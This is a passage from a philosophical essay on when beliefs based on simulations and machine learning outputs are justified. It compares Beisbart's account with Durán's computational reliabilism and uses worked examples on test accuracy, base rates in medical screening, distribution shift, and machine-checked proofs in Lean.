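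Beisbart therefore amends the simple answer by requiring that the scientist also have sufficient reasons to believe that the simulation works as intended. Verification supplies these reasons, typically through several test runs, so a single run is not enough. He keeps this requirement even if, as he suggested in 2012, the scientist and the computer form a coupled system. The computer can contribute to a person's justification only if that person has reason to think it does so successfully.

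### Computational reliabilism

Durán's view, *computational reliabilism*, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 claim that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which does not follow if a bad machine made today's cup by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations, holding that someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it.

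They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether different models of the same target agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They regard verification and validation as stronger sources. As an example of robustness analysis, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other populations linked by travel. Researchers started both from the same initial conditions to compare them.

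Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to algorithms in general and sorts what he now calls *reliability indicators* into three types.

| Type of indicator (2025) | Examples | Sources from 2018 that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation, benchmarks, error rates, careful handling of data | Verification and validation, robustness analysis, history of implementations |
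| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, use of accepted theories and concepts | Expert knowledge |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and testing by other researchers | None |

Durán added the last two types because he thinks good technical performance is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán still considers it unreliable, because its categories have no connection to research on crime and because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show.

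This verdict is sensible, but it does not fit well with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. On that definition, a classifier that kept identifying the faces correctly would be reliable even without the other indicators. The indicators would only be evidence of its reliability, useful only to people who have that evidence.

### A user who knows nothing of the tests

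Suppose a student downloads a pendulum program, enters the starting angle, and gets the correct result that the pendulum's angle after 0.2 seconds is 0.412 radians. Specialists have tested the program thoroughly, but the student doesn't know this. She understands the pendulum equation, and she chose the program because it was the first one she found.

Suppose someone trusts a program's result but would have trusted an untested program just as readily. The program is reliable and the result is true. According to Durán and Formanek's formula, she is justified because a reliable program produced her belief. Beisbart disagrees, because she has no reason to think that the program works.

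This case supports Beisbart better than his own example of the hardware failure does. A reliabilist can say that a program is still reliable if a machine fails once in a long while, so Peter is justified both times. But the reliabilist has to say that a student who happens to download a bad program is not justified, even though she has exactly the same information as the student with the good one.

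Whether this is a problem depends on what the verdict is for. A teacher who knows about the tests may say that the student has used a good source, and reliabilism captures this judgment well. But if the student wonders whether to believe the result, she cannot appeal to tests she has never heard of. Beisbart's account is more useful to her because she can learn from it what she needs to find out.

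Durán and Formanek move somewhat closer to Beisbart by adding to Goldman's theory the requirement that researchers give reasons for considering a verification procedure reliable. They add this because ordinary reliabilism cannot explain why scientists verify and validate their simulations, which was also one of Beisbart's complaints about the simple answer. But the reasons need support too. For example, a simulation of Schelling's checkerboard may mislead if the program that generates its random starting positions is faulty, so somebody has to check that program as well. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Beisbart does not say either, though his scientist also has to rely on tests that she has not fully checked.

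Durán calls his view "externalist", which makes it look further from Beisbart's than it is. He contrasts it with *transparency*, which means justifying an output by showing how the parts of the algorithm produced it. His indicators are external to the algorithm, whereas internalists such as the mentalists care about what is internal to the person. A scientist who has read a good test report has a justification that is external to the algorithm, but her knowledge of the report is in her mind. Beisbart could therefore accept most of Durán's indicators, as long as the scientist knows about them.

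### When mistakes are serious

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) raises a moral objection. People who use machine learning tend to adopt reliabilism without saying so, but reliability alone does not justify using an output that has serious moral consequences. Using such an output also requires moral justification, which has to come from robust human procedures around the machine.

The objection is right about actions, but it does not refute reliabilism as an account of belief. A doctor may be justified in believing that a growth is harmless because a reliable program classified it that way, and still have a duty to order another test before sending the patient home. Beisbart's account has the same limit, since verification does not tell the doctor which risks the patient should bear. Durán allows values to influence how much each indicator counts, but this helps determine whether the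 algorithm is reliable and does not morally justify acting on its result.

Humphreys, himself a reliabilist, argued in 2020 that a few very serious errors can destroy an algorithm's claim to provide knowledge, even if they hardly change its success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software had failed to store a number because the format was too small. The engineers had reused software that worked on Ariane 4 without adequately checking whether it suited the new rocket.

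Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people should suspend or revise their assessment of the algorithm under certain conditions. This fits Ariane 5 well, because a check for the new flight path was missing. However, following this advice can prevent an accident only if somebody finds out beforehand which checks are missing. Like Beisbart's scientist, the engineers need to know something about the tests and cannot rely on a good record alone.

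### Who relies on the output?

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but object that Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the computation alone, when the belief also depends on the person who reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, meant to help with hazards such as dirty bombs. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a process that is reliable for one person but not for another.

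This also lets a reliabilist agree with Beisbart that the student with the pendulum program is not justified. If the process includes how she chooses and reads programs, it is not very reliable. As Schmidt and Blatt point out, Durán has acknowledged that the process includes the setting in which people use the algorithm, but he has not worked out what follows from this.

They also argue that the required success rate depends on what is at stake. In a well-known philosophical example, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues and decide to come back the next day, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost you a small fine, it seems right to say you know the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, you should probably check first. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what you know or only what you should do. Beisbart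 already accepts that how much justification knowledge requires depends on context, though he does not discuss moral stakes.

No single threshold of reliability suits everything the robot does. Suppose it is right 95 times out of 100. This may be good enough for recognising doors, because a police officer will soon notice a mistake, but not for a radiation map if the errors mean the map shows five contaminated rooms in a hundred as safe. The actual KIARA map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer also has to know that it may miss other sources, for example in a contaminated laboratory.

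Most users cannot assess all this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to examine both the system and how people are trained to use it. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Here Schmidt and Blatt agree with Alvarado (2024), a critic of Durán's view, who argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that one needs some information about the inside of a system to know what errors to expect. Durán includes expert knowledge and scientific debate among his indicators, but Schmidt and Blatt think he neglects the institutions that ordinary users depend on.

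Beisbart's and Durán's accounts will usually agree about scientists who have tested their own simulation. Neither requires anyone to follow the whole computation, and both give scientists reason to verify the program and, where they can, to compare its output with data. The accounts differ mainly about people who receive an output without knowing how the program was tested. Those people can satisfy Beisbart's demand for reasons by reading a test report or a certificate, if they also have reason to trust whoever wrote it.

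## Do the same standards work for machine learning?

In 2012, Beisbart doubted that a black-box predictor would count as a simulation, because we must be able to break a simulation's rules down into claims about the target. The pendulum program meets this condition, since each term in its equation stands for gravity, friction or a push.

Many machine learning models do not. A *deep neural network* consists of layers of simple units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on the result. In the most common kind of training, a program adjusts the connections between units until the outputs match a large set of examples with known answers. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) describes networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather. The networks receive the values of four variables at two earlier times, along with some information about terrain and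 sunlight, and predict the same variables for the next two time steps across the globe. Almost no knowledge of meteorology went into building them, yet their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have outperformed conventional models.

One can still restate such a network's forecast as an argument, following Beisbart's 2012 recipe. Some premises give the earlier weather, and another is that the atmosphere evolves as if somebody applied the network to these data. But nobody can break this premise down into claims about air pressure or clouds that a meteorologist could check. It seems to follow, though Beisbart does not draw this conclusion, that the case for a network's outputs must rest mainly on tests against data. Programmers can look for bugs in the code, but there is no conceptual model whose assumptions they could check or whose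 equations the network should solve.

This also limits the range of cases in which a good test result supports trust. Suppose a network is trained to predict the swinging gum from a thousand recorded swings that all start at less than 30 degrees, and then predicts new swings of this kind very well. Its predictions may rest on the approximation that gravity's pull back towards the vertical is proportional to the angle. This is accurate to within 5% up to 30 degrees, but at 60 degrees it overstates the pull by about a fifth. A physicist can see from the pendulum equation that the pull depends on the sine of the angle, and so has a reason to trust the equation beyond the tested range, while users of the network have no such reason to trust its predictions there.

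Beisbart does not seem to have published a full theory of validation for machine learning. He has written mostly about opacity and understanding. Durán and Giorgia Pozzi edited *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026). Beisbart's chapter opens the part on opacity and Durán's opens the part on justification, according to the contents list at the bookseller Ex Libris. Applying Beisbart's standards of justification to networks therefore requires extending them.

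### Why networks are opaque

Beisbart's chapter *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) starts from what scientists and commentators say about the opacity of machine learning. They report difficulties such as accurately predicting what a model will do. Beisbart compares these difficulties to the symptoms of a disease and asks whether Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity is a good diagnosis. On this notion, a process is opaque when people cannot know all of its relevant elements.

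He concludes that Humphreys's notion is part of the diagnosis. It applies to some forms of machine learning and explains some of the difficulties. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that nobody can follow all the computations that train a deep network, or even those that lead from one input to one output. But people can easily follow a small decision tree, which sorts cases using a few simple questions.

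Another cause, according to Beisbart, is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Nobody can follow the millions of steps in a run of the climate model HadCM3, but scientists can say which part of the program deals with the ocean and which with clouds. With a neural network, they may know every connection and still be unable to match the activity of its units to anything they recognise in the data.

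Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the word "opacity": as an umbrella term for all these difficulties, or as the name of one specific problem that does much to explain them. The second option seems more useful for questions about justification. If researchers knew that a network for detecting skin cancer responds to the shape of a mole's border, dermatologists could judge whether this is a sensible basis for a diagnosis, and the case for the network would no longer rest on test data alone.

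### Prediction without understanding

People can be justified in believing a model's prediction even if the model is opaque. Beisbart and Räz note that we may learn from an opaque model whether a tumour is cancerous without improving our scientific understanding of tumours. In his 2025 paper, Beisbart asks when people who learn from a network *that* something is the case also understand *why* it is. He assumes that people can learn such facts from a network, and he accepts that scientists can train networks to make reliable predictions without knowing much about them.

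To understand why a thunderstorm occurred, people need an explanation that is correct, at least in important respects. They also have to accept it, have good reasons for accepting it and be able to draw inferences from it. The network can provide this understanding only if it contains the explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. If the network has nearly always been right about storms, a forecaster may therefore have good reason to expect one without understanding why it is coming.

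European data protection law gives people affected by an algorithm's decision a right to an explanation of it. Beisbart and Räz think these people arguably want to know the reasons that justify the decision, which does not require a full account of how the model works.

### A good test score and a doubtful diagnosis

If the case for a network rests mainly on tests, it matters what a test can justify. Suppose a network examines X-ray images for a certain kind of tumour and is right about 950 of 1,000 patients whose images played no part in its training. If these patients are a random sample of the relevant population, one can estimate the network's accuracy as

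0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000)

or about 93.6% to 96.4%. Ranges calculated in this way contain the true accuracy for about 95% of samples.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what such guarantees require. The developers must not use the test data to choose the model, so strictly speaking they can use a test set only once. Tuned simulations have the same problem. It is severe for deep networks, which can closely fit even random noise in training and then fail on new cases. The guarantees also cover only cases from the same population as the test data.

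Even if the developers meet all these conditions, a given diagnosis may be much less than 95% likely to be right. Suppose the network was tested on 500 patients with the tumour and 500 without it, and was right about 475 in each group. Its *sensitivity* (the share of sick people it detects) and its *specificity* (the share of healthy people it clears) are then both 95%.

Now a doctor uses the network to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom (1%) have the tumour. It flags 95 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 95 of the 590 positive results, or about 16%, are right, while 9,405 of the 9,410 negative results are. The overall accuracy is still 95%.

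The 16% figure is uncertain because a test with 500 healthy patients only narrows the specificity to between about 93% and 97%. The share of positive results that are right could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 24%. Even at 24%, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should not believe a positive result.

So people can validate a model and still lack warrant for believing one of its outputs. Beisbart's account allows for this, because on it people validate a simulation for an intended use. The test supports using the network on a group in which half the people are sick, but a doctor screening the public also has to factor in the disease rate.

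### Which cases should count?

The example raises a problem for reliabilists, who have to say over which cases a process must be reliable. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that the range cannot include all possible cases, because virtually no network would be reliable across them. When Alcorn and colleagues showed vehicles in unusual positions to a vision model, it misclassified 97% of the possible poses and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Yet people can plausibly get justified beliefs from such models under ordinary conditions. Buijsman therefore proposes restricting the range according to what the person believes and how similar the input is to the actual one.

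This seems right for the doctor. To assess a positive result, the doctor should look at positive results for similar people, 16% of which are right, and ignore the many correct negative results that raise the overall accuracy to 95%.

Buijsman argues that the leading accounts of how to individuate processes do not let us avoid restricting the range by describing the process more narrowly, say as believing positive results in a screening programme. On one account, the process depends on the person's evidence, and a user who sees only the output has the same kind of evidence whatever the input was. From Beisbart's point of view, this is a reason for the user to get more evidence. A doctor can work out the 16% from the accuracy and the disease rate, but not from the accuracy alone.

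Buijsman's proposal has its own difficulty, because the similarities people see between inputs may not be the ones that affect a network's output. Changing a single pixel can change the output dramatically, although a person would hardly notice the difference. To know which cases are relevantly similar, we need to know what the network responds to, which is hard to find out because the network is opaque.

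A network can also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, even if its overall score is high. In the public talk *Bessere Medizin durch Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("Better medicine through artificial intelligence?", 2025), Beisbart defines bias minimally as a difference in how well an AI system performs for different groups. One cause he mentions is the underrepresentation of some groups in the training data. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test patients belong to one group and 100 to another. If the network is right about 873 patients in the first group and 77 in the second, its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy for the second group is only 77%.

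### What changes at a new hospital

A second hospital that adopts the network may have different patients and machines. The following table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter.

| Setting | Disease rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Specialist clinic | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 83% |
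| Public screening | 1% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 16% |
| Public screening with a different scanner | 1% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 6% |

A doctor can correct for a different disease rate with a simple calculation. The drop in specificity in the last row is more dangerous, because nobody can calculate it from the original test. One possible cause is what Grote and colleagues call *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer only in some settings. For example, a network may use annotations in the margins of medical images. If staff at the first hospital tend to annotate the images of sick patients, the test images from that hospital will contain the same clue, and the network will pass. At the second hospital, staff may annotate images for other reasons.

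Conditions can also change at the same hospital. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its initial symptoms lost their predictive value.

The obvious remedy is to test the network again on local patients and repeat the test periodically. Grote and colleagues add that even an accurate network may not help doctors make better decisions, so ideally one would also run randomised trials. They are less confident about two of the other sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list, expert knowledge and a history of implementations. Both presuppose settled standards for using a model, which machine learning often disrupts. For instance, judges have no agreed rule for how much weight to give an algorithm's risk estimate.

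*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a direct measure of one part of the problem. The measure, called the *Justification Deficit*, is the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit.

This measure would expose a network that reads annotations, but it is limited as a general standard of justification. Outside such benchmarks, people often do not know the causal structure. A feature can also be good evidence of an outcome without causing it. For example, a doctor may reasonably infer an infection from a fever, even though the fever does not cause the infection. If "causally irrelevant" covers everything that is not a cause of the outcome, the measure is too strict. It is probably more useful as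 a warning that the model may fail when conditions change.

### Trusting a doctor and relying on a program

Most patients cannot carry out any of these tests, so they have to trust somebody. In his talk, Beisbart discusses Joshua Hatherley's argument about the limits of trust in medical AI. According to Hatherley, people who trust somebody count on their competence, but also expect goodwill and build a relationship. He thinks we can trust other people in this sense, but not AI. If AI becomes more competent than doctors, he argues, it will replace them, and trust will disappear from medicine, where it matters.

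Beisbart objects that complete replacement is not the only option. Hospitals can reorganise the work so that trust remains. He agrees that some attitudes are appropriate towards people but not towards AI, but thinks that whether the relationships disappear depends on how people use the technology. He also says that AI can make medicine better and more effective, and calls for public education, public discussion and legal standards.

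These remarks concern ethics more than the justification of beliefs, but they fit with what Beisbart says about simulations. Good evidence about a program can justify trusting it if trust only means relying on a result without checking it oneself, but no test score can make trust appropriate if trust requires goodwill. The two kinds of trust can also work together, since a patient who trusts her doctor expects, among other things, that the doctor knows how often a positive result is wrong.

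### Outputs that people can check one by one

Some outputs do not require any trust in the model. Suppose a network states that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, so it doesn't matter whether the network usually gets such questions right.

Mathematical proofs allow the same kind of check on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI also revised 14 others, for example to repair proofs or correct statements.

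Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. If a step does not follow from what came before, Lean rejects the proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians.

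A proof that passes this check warrants belief in the theorem. The check applies to the proof itself, so mathematicians don't need to know how the model found it or how often the model makes mistakes. They don't even need to follow the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to survey by hand. Mathematicians do need reasons to trust Lean, which is also a program and has had a bug, but examining one checker that many people use is easier than examining every new model. This extends Beisbart's requirement that scientists have reasons to believe their program works, with the checker taking the place of the model.

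Somebody also has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In the code for one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Readers of these papers have to check the remaining steps in the traditional way.

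Most empirical predictions can't be checked this way, because their truth depends on the world and not only on what follows from accepted premises. People can compare a weather forecast with the weather only when they no longer need the forecast, and they would have to wait decades to check a projection of the sea level in 2100.

Doctors are in a better position, since they can often order another test. In the screening example, they could biopsy only the 590 people with a positive result instead of all 10,000. If the biopsies were accurate, they would find 95 of the 100 tumours. The positive results would have been useful even though none of them justified believing that the patient had a tumour. But nobody would check the 9,410 people with a negative result, and five of them would have a tumour.
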